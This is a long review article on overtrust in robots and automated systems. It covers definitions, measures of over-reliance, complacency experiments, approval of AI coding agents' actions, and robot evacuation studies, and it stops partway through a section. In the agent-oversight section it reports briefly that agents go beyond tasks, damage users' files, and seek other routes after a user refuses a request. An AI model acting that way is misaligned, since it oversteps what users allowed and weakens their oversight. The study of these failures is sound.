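# How overtrust in robots and automated systems arises from design, individual psychology and institutions

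## What overtrust is and how it is measured

Overtrust is trust in a robot or an automated system that goes beyond what the system can do in the situation at hand. Computer-based decision aids attracted wide interest in the early 1980s, and early studies found users trusting advice that was clearly wrong or irrelevant, according to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023). The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty also overtrusted its navigation system. They did not step in when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, contrasts this case with the opposite one of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

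### Trust, reliance and related terms

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's output or leaving a task to it. Lee and See connect the two using a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action unless circumstances get in the way. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or doing so takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust.

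Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Lee and See add resolution, which is how precisely trust varies with capability. A driver who trusts a lane-keeping system equally in sunshine and in fog, though it works far worse in fog, may trust it about the right amount on average but still overtrust it in fog.

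*Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021) uses a different definition, based on risk, from the roboticist Alan Wagner and co-workers. They say a person overtrusts a robot by underestimating the loss if the robot fails, the chance that it will fail, or both. The expected harm is the chance of failure multiplied by the loss, so a person can misjudge it by getting either one wrong. For example, a passenger may know exactly how often an automated car makes mistakes but expect a dented bumper when the likely result is a fatal crash. That passenger's trust is well calibrated to the car's reliability, but it is still overtrust by Wagner's definition because the passenger underestimates the loss.

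Researchers usually take over-reliance as the sign of overtrust. A person over-relies when they follow a system, or fail to check it, even though doing otherwise would have been better. For example, people in a simulated fire followed a robot that had made a mistake shortly before. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that over-reliance is an action, distinct from any feeling about the system, and that it is mostly unintentional.

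Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own search and judgement. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two errors that result from it. A nurse makes an error of commission by giving the dose that the software proposes even though the patient's chart contradicts it. If the nurse overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs because no alert appeared, the error is one of omission.

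Complacency is monitoring a system too little while assuming that it works. It often accompanies overtrust, but Aroyo and colleagues define complacency as a lack of vigilance and overtrust as actively crediting the system with abilities it lacks. Someone who rarely checks a system may still have an accurate view of it, and checking rarely can even be rational when failures are uncommon and checks take a lot of effort.

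Researchers use these words inconsistently. Aroyo and colleagues describe automation bias as thinking that technology is more capable than it is, which is nearly the same as overtrust, while Kahn and colleagues use the term for a tendency to over-rely on technology. Definitions of trust also vary, so two studies that both report "trust" may have studied different things. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (de Souza, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 articles on trust in robots. Ten did not define trust, and only six used Lee and See's definition.

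### Where the causes lie

A pilot's overtrust in an autopilot can result from the cockpit display, the pilot's own experience or the airline's training. Two schemes for classifying such causes come from quite different kinds of work.

Aroyo and colleagues based their research agenda on a half-day online workshop held in September 2020 at RO-MAN, a conference on human-robot interaction. The workshop included seven contributed talks and had twenty-five participants, from fields including law, anthropology and robotics engineering. In the last session, the participants named the issues they found most pressing and the moderators grouped them. Eleven authors then developed the results into a six-point agenda. The first point is the need for a shared definition of overtrust. Two points concern interactions between people and robots, covering deception and the human-like features that lead people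 to misjudge a machine. The other three address the range of parties who share responsibility for a robot's safety, liability rules that divide the risk among them, and public education. The agenda reflects experts' priorities, and Aroyo and colleagues do not present it as complete. The organisers advertised the workshop on Twitter and through their own networks, so a different group of participants might well have produced a different list.

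In a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn and colleagues group the factors behind automation bias into three tiers. The user tier covers a person's knowledge, experience and confidence. The technical design tier covers the system, its interface and the feedback it gives, and the organisation tier covers training, procedures and policy. The case studies are Tesla's driver assistance for the user, the cockpit philosophies of Airbus and Boeing for design, and the US Army's Patriot and US Navy's AEGIS weapon systems for the organisation. Three cases cannot establish how much each tier contributes, and the cases overlap tiers. The Tesla study, for example, includes the US road-safety regulator's conclusion that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. Kahn and colleagues also set aside time pressure, workload and stress,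 though they acknowledge that these can strengthen or weaken automation bias.

The two schemes can be combined into three levels. The technical level covers the system and its interface, the individual level covers the person using it, and the institutional level covers organisations, laws, markets and culture. Kahn and colleagues include regulation in the organisation tier, whereas Aroyo and colleagues treat liability law as a separate category. The effect of a factor at one level can depend on a factor at another, which researchers call a cross-level interaction. For example, a warning light may work well for trained operators but do nothing for untrained ones.

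### Questionnaires and behaviour

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so they have to infer it. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) sort the ways of doing this into self-report, behaviour and physiological signals such as brain activity. Self-report is very common. In a typical questionnaire, used in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people rate six statements, including "I trust the AI" and "I can depend on the AI", on a seven-point scale.

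The trust questionnaire that AI researchers use most dates from 2000, and its designers meant it to measure a single quantity. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested it on 1,485 people who watched and rated both trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The answers fell along two dimensions, trust and distrust, which a single total score does not separate.

Complete trust is quite reasonable in a system that almost never fails, so no cut-off on a rating scale can identify overtrust without a figure for the system's actual reliability. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) surveyed 938 people about police facial recognition and biometric payment, and they treat the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of overtrust. But their respondents judged the systems from a short video. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) makes a similar point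 about a newer three-item scale. Scores on it respond to changes in how trustworthy a system is and predict people's intention to rely on it, but a high or low score alone does not establish good judgement.

Trust ratings are also a poor predictor of behaviour. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed earlier studies and concluded that the average correlation between trust and reliance across people was quite low, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), the overall correlation between trust ratings and agreement with the AI was moderate (*r* = 0.425), so trust ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. This figure should be interpreted cautiously because the correlations reported within the separate experimental groups were negative.

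People's reliance on a system sometimes doesn't match their stated trust in it. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they had little trust in AI, citing fabricated answers and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more, but social barriers made them less willing to turn to them. Aroyo and colleagues describe a similar result from an experiment in which a robot's erratic behaviour affected how reliable people thought it was, but not their willingness to carry out its requests, even odd ones.

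Ibrahim and colleagues explain that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A hurried employee may follow a system she privately doubts, so a researcher cannot infer overtrust from her behavior. A researcher also cannot infer over-reliance from a high trust score.

The crudest behavioural measure of reliance is the agreement fraction, the share of decisions that match the AI's. It counts a match as reliance even when the person would have given the same answer alone. Most experimenters now avoid this by asking participants for a first answer, then showing the AI's advice and letting them revise. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. It allows researchers to compute a switch fraction, the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts switches only where the first answer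 differed from the AI's, since matching advice gives people no reason to switch. The two-step design is less realistic because it makes people think before they see the advice, which many users outside the laboratory never do. Such experiments may therefore understate everyday over-reliance.

Researchers can also record whether people check a system's output, for example by opening the source, redoing the calculation or looking out of the window. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a simulation of many interacting users, lets each user solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the AI and verify its answer. This separates using AI from failing to check it, which an agreement fraction does not. But checking is weak evidence about trust. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises the possibility that people who can look something up quickly while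 using a chatbot do so routinely, whatever they think of the chatbot. Where independent checks are slow or impossible, people may fail to check for that reason alone.

### Error rates and the need for a benchmark

The most common measures of over-reliance compare people's decisions with the right answers. For example, an aid might be right in 80 of 100 cases, and a user might treat its outputs as follows.

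| The aid's output | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the user accepts, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The under-reliance rate is the share of right outputs that the user rejects, here 8 of 80, or 10%. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which deals with AI tools for lawyers, uses the complements of these rates, the share of wrong outputs caught (40% here) and the share of right outputs accepted (90%).

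The 60% rate leaves out the eight right outputs that the user rejected, so it can look like a clearer case of overtrust than it is. The user accepted 72 right outputs and rejected 8 wrong ones. If the user replaces each of those 8 with the right answer, the score is 80 out of 100. Someone who accepted every output without reading it would also score 80, because the eight errors the user corrected are offset by the eight right outputs the user rejected.

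So accepting some wrong advice does not by itself prove overtrust. A second user might get 60 of 100 cases right alone and be unable to tell the aid's good outputs from its bad ones. This person does best by accepting every output. The over-reliance rate is then 100%, even though the person's trust may match the aid's reliability exactly.

The verdict also depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which Wagner's *L* represents. If accepting a wrong output does ten times the harm of rejecting a right one, blind acceptance does 20 × 10 = 200 units of harm, and the first user's behaviour does 12 × 10 + 8 = 128. The first user's scrutiny is then well worth having, even though it did not improve plain accuracy.

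Judging whether someone relied too much on an aid requires knowing what they would have done without it. Suppose each case has two possible answers, and the first user answers all 100 cases alone before seeing the aid's output. The user and the aid agree in 56 cases, where both are right in 48 and both are wrong in 8. In the other 44, the aid is right in 32 and the user in 12. The user then switches to the aid's answer in 24 of the 32 and in 4 of the 12. These numbers match the table exactly but change how its 12 accepted errors should be interpreted. The user gave up a right answer in only 4 of them and had already made the same mistake alone in the other 8.

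*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only disagreements, on the ground that nobody can infer reliance when the person and the AI agree from the start. Two measures build on this idea. Relative AI reliance is how often the user switches to right advice after a wrong first answer, here in 24 of 32 cases, or 75%. Relative self-reliance is how often the user keeps a right first answer despite wrong advice, here in 8 of 12 cases, or 67%. The user was therefore misled in a third of the cases where that could happen, compared with 60% under the older approach. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using the older approach, ten using the newer one and two using a third.

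Published percentages are therefore hard to compare. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where human teams answered questions with AI help, the AI misled teams in 1.7% of the cases in which they had first been right, and the teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help. The first figure could have been quite different if it had been calculated over all wrong AI outputs. Counting only disagreements can also miss a false sense of confirmation. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, under-reliance rose to 64.5%.

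The most thorough attempt at a benchmark comes from decision theory. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that the usual rates mix up two failings, relying too much in general and relying in the wrong cases. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of following the AI, given that its recommendation differs from the person's own. In the example that is 28 of 44, or 64%. They then compare the person's score, *B*, with three others:

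- The rational baseline, *R*₀, is the better of always following the AI and always following the person. In the example it is 80.
- The rational benchmark, *R*, is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations and makes the best choice between them. It can be at most 92 here, which would take the right choice in all 44 disagreements.
- A third score, *R*ₘ, belongs to an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but who picks the best cases for it. Here it is 88.

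The gap *R* − *R*₀ is the most that combining person and AI could add, 12 points in the example. Reliance loss is (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀), or 4/12. Discrimination loss is (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀), or 8/12, so two thirds of the user's shortfall comes from following the aid in the wrong cases. The ideal decision-maker would follow the aid in 32 of the 44 disagreements, or 73%, so the user relies on the aid too little despite having a 60% over-reliance rate.

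Much depends on how one sets *R*. Setting *R* at 92 means assuming that each case contains information showing whether the person or the aid is right. If no case does, the ideal decision-maker follows the aid in all 44 disagreements and scores 80, and no gain is possible. Researchers can only estimate *R* from real data, and Guo and colleagues give methods for finding an upper and a lower bound.

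Their re-analyses of published experiments show why the distinction matters. In a study where people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, always following the AI would have produced better results than the participants achieved in almost every condition, so the experiment could hardly show what human judgement adds. Another study used questions from a law-school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. Over-reliance had been the suspected reason why explanations of the AI's answers did not help. Participants followed the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions. Lowering their overall trust would have done little good, because they needed help telling the AI's good answers from its bad ones.

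A later experiment supports this. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), all three interventions in a 2025 study of language models reduced over-reliance in at least some set-ups, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, which means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. A researcher who counted only accepted errors would therefore have judged the interventions successful.

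*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* distinguishes three quantities: the user's belief about the AI, the amount of unchecked use, and the error relative to an all-knowing "oracle" that relies on either the AI or the user, whichever is better. The modeller knows the oracle's choice in a simulation, but in real use somebody has to establish the right answer, which is difficult for much of what people now ask of AI. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, and that personal and ethical advice has no agreed standard of correctness. For such uses, researchers cannot yet determine how much reliance is too much from either error rates or the decision-theoretic benchmark.

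## How reliable performance teaches people to stop checking

A system that works well gives people good reason to check it less. Checking takes time, and after a long run of correct outputs it almost never finds an error. Over-reliance can therefore result from good performance alone, even if the design doesn't mislead users and the user is conscientious.

A pharmacist may at first open every bottle her dispensing machine fills and compare the pills with the prescription. After a few hundred bottles without a mistake, she opens one in ten. When the machine does make a mistake, she probably won't open that bottle. Even if she does, she may miss the mistake because she expects to see the right pills and is thinking about the next customer. Unless the patient comes back to complain, she never learns of the mistake and still believes the machine has a perfect record.

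The habit of not checking is hard to reverse because checking is how people notice that a system has gotten worse. Someone who rarely checks gets no feedback on whether the system is working or failing.

Mehrotra and colleagues report that in the 1980s Knee and Schryver traced misplaced trust partly to consistent, reliable performance on tasks that the operator did not fully understand. Some operators lacked training or experience, and others had no active part in running the system. Knee and Schryver thought these conditions could lead to "blind reliance", in which the operator accepts whatever the machine does.

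### Experiments on complacency

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that reliable automation makes people miss its failures. Forty people each completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a PC. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any the routine missed. The routine's detection rate stayed either high or low throughout for some participants, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

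After about 20 minutes, participants using automation whose performance stayed constant were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those using automation whose performance varied. Some of the constant automation was consistently poor, so the result suggests that consistency matters as well as quality. Changes in an aid's performance repeatedly remind people to watch it.

When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. They could evidently see the failures, but missed them when they also had to attend to steering and fuel management.

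Real systems often fail far more rarely than the routine in that simulation. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) tested automation that failed only once in a 30-minute session. More people detected the failure when it came in the first 10 minutes than in the last 10. This happened with a simple monitoring task and with a complex one that people did alongside other tasks. People who had only the complex task detected the failure equally well in both periods.

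This experiment shows that people can become poor at monitoring a system after only half an hour of faultless operation. But boredom or fatigue from watching a screen for that long could explain part of the decline, especially in the simple task.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey drew such findings together and explained complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people allocate attention. A reliable and consistent system, a heavy workload and a favourable attitude to technology all draw attention away from the automated task, and a person can look straight at the right gauge without taking in what it shows. This inattention gets stronger when nothing bad follows and weakens when the person notices a failure. They found the problem in experts as well as novices.

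### Higher degrees of automation

Designers also decide how much of a task to automate. A ship's navigation system might display nearby vessels, predict which ones will come too close, recommend a turn, or make the turn itself. The degree of automation rises when the system takes over later stages of the task or does more of the work within a stage.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the view that a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while the system works, but makes results worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall. Their view rests on a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. The average rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 in routine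 operation and −0.34 after a complete breakdown, when people had to take the task back. The harm seemed most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action, for example from predicting a ship collision to recommending a turn.

These correlations do not isolate overtrust. A person may take over badly because they have lost track of the situation or are out of practice, even if they never believed that the system could not fail.

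Researchers also disagree about whether the trade-off applies to skilled operators in complex workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, considered the existing evidence for such settings weak. They tested the prediction with expert operators performing realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested the effect. The meta-analysis is therefore a better guide to laboratory tasks than to the work of experienced control-room crews.

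### When checking is worth the cost

Missing a failure does not prove that a person checked too little. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection to complacency research in *Attention and complacency* (2000). Someone with several things to watch will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs, even if they divide their attention perfectly. Monitoring is too low only if it falls below the optimal rate, so researchers need to work out that rate before they call anyone complacent. The missed malfunctions in the 1993 experiment show that constant automation makes failures easier to miss, but they do not show that participants were wrong to look away.

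The following condition illustrates what the optimal rate depends on. It is a simplified calculation, and people do not necessarily reason this way. A check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check finds the error, *L* is the loss that finding it prevents, and *c* is the cost of the check. Suppose a check finds 80% of errors, an undetected error costs $1,000 and a check costs $5 of someone's time. Checking then pays when *p* is above 5 / (0.8 × 1,000), or 0.625%.

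The user does not know *p* and has to estimate it from experience. Suppose the user starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior). After *n* faultless uses, the estimated error rate is 1/(*n* + 2). It falls below 0.625% after 159 uses and reaches 1/302, or about 0.33%, after 300. At that rate, a $5 check saves only $2.65 on average, so the user stops checking.

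But 300 faultless uses are weak evidence about rare errors. A system with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 uses without a mistake. At that rate, each check saves $8 and is still worth making. Under the user's assumptions, there is about a 15% chance that the error rate is high enough to make checking worthwhile.

Stopping is still reasonable if the user only wants to minimize the expected effort and losses on the next use. But a check also provides information about the system. A user who stops completely will not discover that the system was worse than it seemed, or that a software update has made it worse. Occasional checks can therefore be worthwhile even when each one takes more effort than its immediate benefit justifies.

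The estimate of 0.33% also assumes that every error would have come to light. Suppose the user checked only 30 of the 300 outputs and had no way to learn of errors in the other 270. Even if those checks were certain to catch any error in the 30, the estimate should be 1/32, or about 3.1%, which is five times the break-even point. By counting the unchecked outputs as successes, the user gets an estimate about nine times too low and stops checking when it is still well worth the effort. This user overtrusts the system, although someone who had checked all 300 outputs might not.

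Designers influence *p* through the quality of the system, and *c* and *d* through what the interface shows. A research tool that displays the relevant passage beside each claim makes checks quicker and more likely to catch an error. A user's skill at recognising errors raises *d*, and each user also forms a personal estimate of *p*. Employers affect *c* by how much time they allow for checking, and employers and the law together determine who bears the loss. If an error costs a customer $1,000 but costs the employee who missed it only $50, checking is financially worthwhile for the employee only when *p* is above 12.5%.

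Because *p*, *d* and *L* multiply, changing one may have little effect if another is close to zero. A warning that a system often makes mistakes raises the user's estimate of *p*, but a user who cannot recognise the mistakes still gains nothing by checking. Factors at different levels can interact in this way.

### How approval of AI agents changes with use

AI agents use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, for example by running commands and editing files. Many coding agents ask for permission before they act, which gives the user a chance to check each request. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) distinguishes approving actions from reviewing the code that the agent writes, because an action can have effects that never appear in the code. For example, an agent might delete a folder while writing a program that has no errors. Researchers know little about whether developers who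 review code carefully are equally careful about the actions they approve.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used logs from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to compare users with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic says the gradual rise suggests that trust builds steadily, much as the checking condition would predict for users who see few errors.

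There are other possible explanations. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, and Anthropic acknowledges that some users may have taken a while to change a setting they never liked. People who reach 750 sessions are also unlikely to be typical of new users, and may have been more willing to delegate from the start. And people may repeatedly approve actions out of habit or a need to keep working, without trusting the agent more. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, practitioners said they had given up reviewing agents' actions because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

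Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026 users were approving 97% of permission requests. This rate alone is little evidence of how carefully they read the requests, because most are probably for safe, routine commands, and a careful user would also approve nearly all of them.

Anthropic describes a more informative experiment in the same announcement. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know which behaviour the study was measuring. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. This pattern closely resembles the 1996 result, in which people were more likely to miss a single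 failure if it came later in the session.

The testers had less to lose than most users because they worked in an environment where mistakes could not harm their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was announcing that an automated check would replace most permission requests. The 13.6% figure does not separate testers who never read the command from those who read it but missed the danger.

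This distinction matters because reading a request doesn't always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative. Requests typically show a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Such requests have a low *d* in the checking condition, and reading hundreds of them in a session takes a lot of effort. Users who turn them off may be responding sensibly to a badly designed check, even though they expose themselves to serious losses.

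Reviews of finished code show a similar pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers seven months in which 400 people made 11,429 reviews of changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of proposals in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. About half of the reviewers (52%) approved a larger share of proposals in the second half of their reviews than in the first, but 28% approved a smaller share.

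Yu and colleagues tested several explanations and concluded that habit under a growing workload fits the evidence better than a justified rise in trust. The typical proposal hardly changed in size, so later ones were not obviously easier to review. A reviewer's experience predicted approval much better than the calendar date did. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

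Habit may not explain these results, though. Better code from agents would also have raised approval of agents' code without affecting approval of human code, and the study did not directly measure code quality. Reviewers may also have learnt which tasks to give to agents, which would make approval rise with experience. Fewer comments are only partial evidence of less scrutiny, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to comment on. To separate habit from justified trust, researchers would need to know how many faulty proposals reviewers approved at each stage.

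### Step-by-step approval and other forms of oversight

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes oversight as supervising agents so that people can recognise and address the agents' failures. A user can do this by approving every action, but also by agreeing on a plan beforehand, watching the agent work and interrupting it, or testing the result.

Anthropic's usage data offer some evidence that users change how they oversee an agent as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic argues that new users approve actions in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions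 per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

But users also interrupt for reasons other than checking the agent's work. When Anthropic used Claude to classify interruptions by reason, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user had already received enough help. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic mentions. Interruptions per turn can also rise without closer attention, because longer turns give users more time to interrupt. The data therefore show that many experienced users remain involved, but not whether they catch a larger share of the agent's errors.

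People seem more willing to question an agent's overall plan than its individual actions. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent sets out what it intends to do, and the user can edit the plan before work begins. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* presents this as a response to users tuning out repeated permission requests. Users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the gap may exist because people disagree with plans more often than with routine commands. Reviewing one plan also takes far less attention than reviewing dozens of commands, and users are better able to judge a plan.

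Approving a plan cannot replace oversight of what happens afterwards. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that an agent can stay within its permissions and still go beyond the task, and that agents look for another route when a user refuses a request. The study recommends that permission requests show whether an action can be undone, which would help users save their attention for the actions with the largest *L*. Only 0.8% of actions on Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build agents, appeared to be irreversible, so a person could realistically examine those closely even if checking every action was impractical.

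Oversight of this kind works only if people still pay attention when it matters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking whether users ask for more information as the stakes rise, because a reviewer who has stopped asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. This measure could distinguish an experienced user who watches selectively from one who has stopped watching, even if both approve everything automatically.

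In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw, far more than the testers did, but it let the other 116 through. A user who relies on the check will see fewer failures, and so will have less practice at noticing them and less reason to look. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

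## How a robot's appearance and a system's interface invite overtrust

People also judge a system by how it looks and what it displays, often before they have seen it work. A sign on a robot's side, a human-like face or a fluent explanation can make a system seem more capable without improving it. Such cues may explain why people keep following a system they have just seen fail.

### The evacuation experiment

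In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot in a fire after watching it do an ordinary task. All 26 participants followed it, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier.

*In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech, 2016) describes an experiment whose participants did not know there would be an emergency. A robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side led them to a conference room while a hidden researcher controlled it. For half of them, it first went into the wrong room and travelled in circles. The participants closed the door, filled in a survey and read a magazine article while artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit up in red, pointing with white arms towards an exit at the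 back of the building. They could instead have gone back to the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

The researchers then tested worse failures on 16 more people in three small groups. In one group, the robot stopped moving on the way to the room, and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another, it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture during the emergency, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World (*Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?*, 2016) that 37 of all 42 people followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. The five who did not follow must all have been in the small groups, so 11 of those 16 people followed.

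Georgia Tech reports that participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Fewer participants followed the robot when it made such errors, but the groups of five or six were too small to estimate the size of the effect.

Ignoring the robot's earlier mistakes was not entirely unreasonable, because finding a meeting room is a different task from knowing which exit is safe, and the robot's sign suggested that it was built for emergencies. The researchers suspected that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure. Wagner's *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) mentions that seemingly trivial additions such as signs had changed the results of earlier experiments. But Robinette and colleagues did not compare this robot with a plainer one, so they could not tell how much its sign, lights and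 arms contributed.

### Other explanations for the result

Participants may have followed the robot because they felt safe. Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, report that they gave the emergency low scores for realism, although their scores for confusion changed noticeably. Someone who thinks a fire is staged expects to lose nothing by going the wrong way. By the risk-based definition of overtrust, that person has not overtrusted the robot, because they have judged the likely loss correctly.

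Participants' explanations afterwards suggest the opposite. Wagner, Borenstein and Howard (2018), in *Communications of the ACM*, report that most said they had followed the robot because it knew more than they did, or because nobody could or would program it to lead people astray. However, people are often wrong about why they acted, and Wagner notes that participants' accounts in evacuation studies often conflict with their recorded movements.

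Another possibility is that participants never weighed the robot against the exit sign. According to Wagner's slides, participants focused on the robot and few noticed the sign. The robot's bright lights and moving arms may therefore have worked by drawing attention away from the sign, without making the robot seem more reliable. Failing to notice the sign cannot be the whole explanation, though, because participants also knew the way they had come in.

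People may also do what a robot asks out of politeness or a wish to help. In a 2017 study by Booth and colleagues, a robot waited at the locked door of a student dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Wagner, Borenstein and Howard report that groups did so about 70% of the time, and individuals about 80% of the time when it was carrying food. Of the 15 people who suspected that it might be carrying a bomb, 13 let it in. They may have thought a bomb very unlikely, but confidence in the robot is unlikely to be why they complied.

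Salem and colleagues (2015) separated trust from compliance more directly. In their experiment, a robot's erratic behaviour lowered people's trust in it but not their willingness to obey it. Aroyo and colleagues report that people carried out most of its odd requests, even ones that damaged property or leaked information. People may have complied out of courtesy, or because they believed the researchers would not let anything really bad happen.

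The last possible explanation is that participants were obeying the experimenter, who had told them that the robot would guide them to the room. This cannot explain the dormitory result, because those people did not know they were in an experiment. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual-reality test designed to rule it out. Participants first tour a university building with a robot, which reminds them that they can leave it and go anywhere, tells them that any visible exit will work, and asks them to lead the way out by whichever exit they like. In a second building, the robot makes two navigation errors, and then a gunman attacks. The robot advises hiding even though there are exits nearby, and finally leads the participant towards a distant exit close to the gunman. In a comparison condition, it switches itself off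 when the attack begins.

UC Merced, Holbrook's university, reports that over half of the participants in one of his group's virtual-reality studies delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay. That suggests a robot can influence people even when they know they are free to ignore it. But people also naturally hide from gunfire, so the figure needs to be compared with how many stay when the robot gives no advice.

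### Robots against crowds

In a real evacuation, people usually see others running for an exit. In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner (2019) tested how people respond when a robot directs them one way and a crowd runs the other. They recruited 480 people online to move through a simulated office. A robot first led each participant to a meeting room, either directly or by an obviously roundabout route. An emergency then began, with a 40-second countdown. The robot either led participants to the exit or stood still and pointed them to the next of three robots along the route. Some participants also saw a crowd run the opposite way.

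| Percentage who followed the robot | No crowd | Crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Robot leads, no earlier mistake | 75 | 45 |
| Robot leads, earlier mistake | 60 | 12 |
| Robot points, no earlier mistake | 27 | 2 |
| Robot points, earlier mistake | 19 | 3 |

Far more people followed a robot that led them than one that pointed, but the difference was not statistically significant when the robot had both made a mistake and faced a crowd. This does not necessarily mean that people trusted the leading robot more, because, as Wagner points out, people sent from one pointing robot to another may not be able to see the next one and may get confused.

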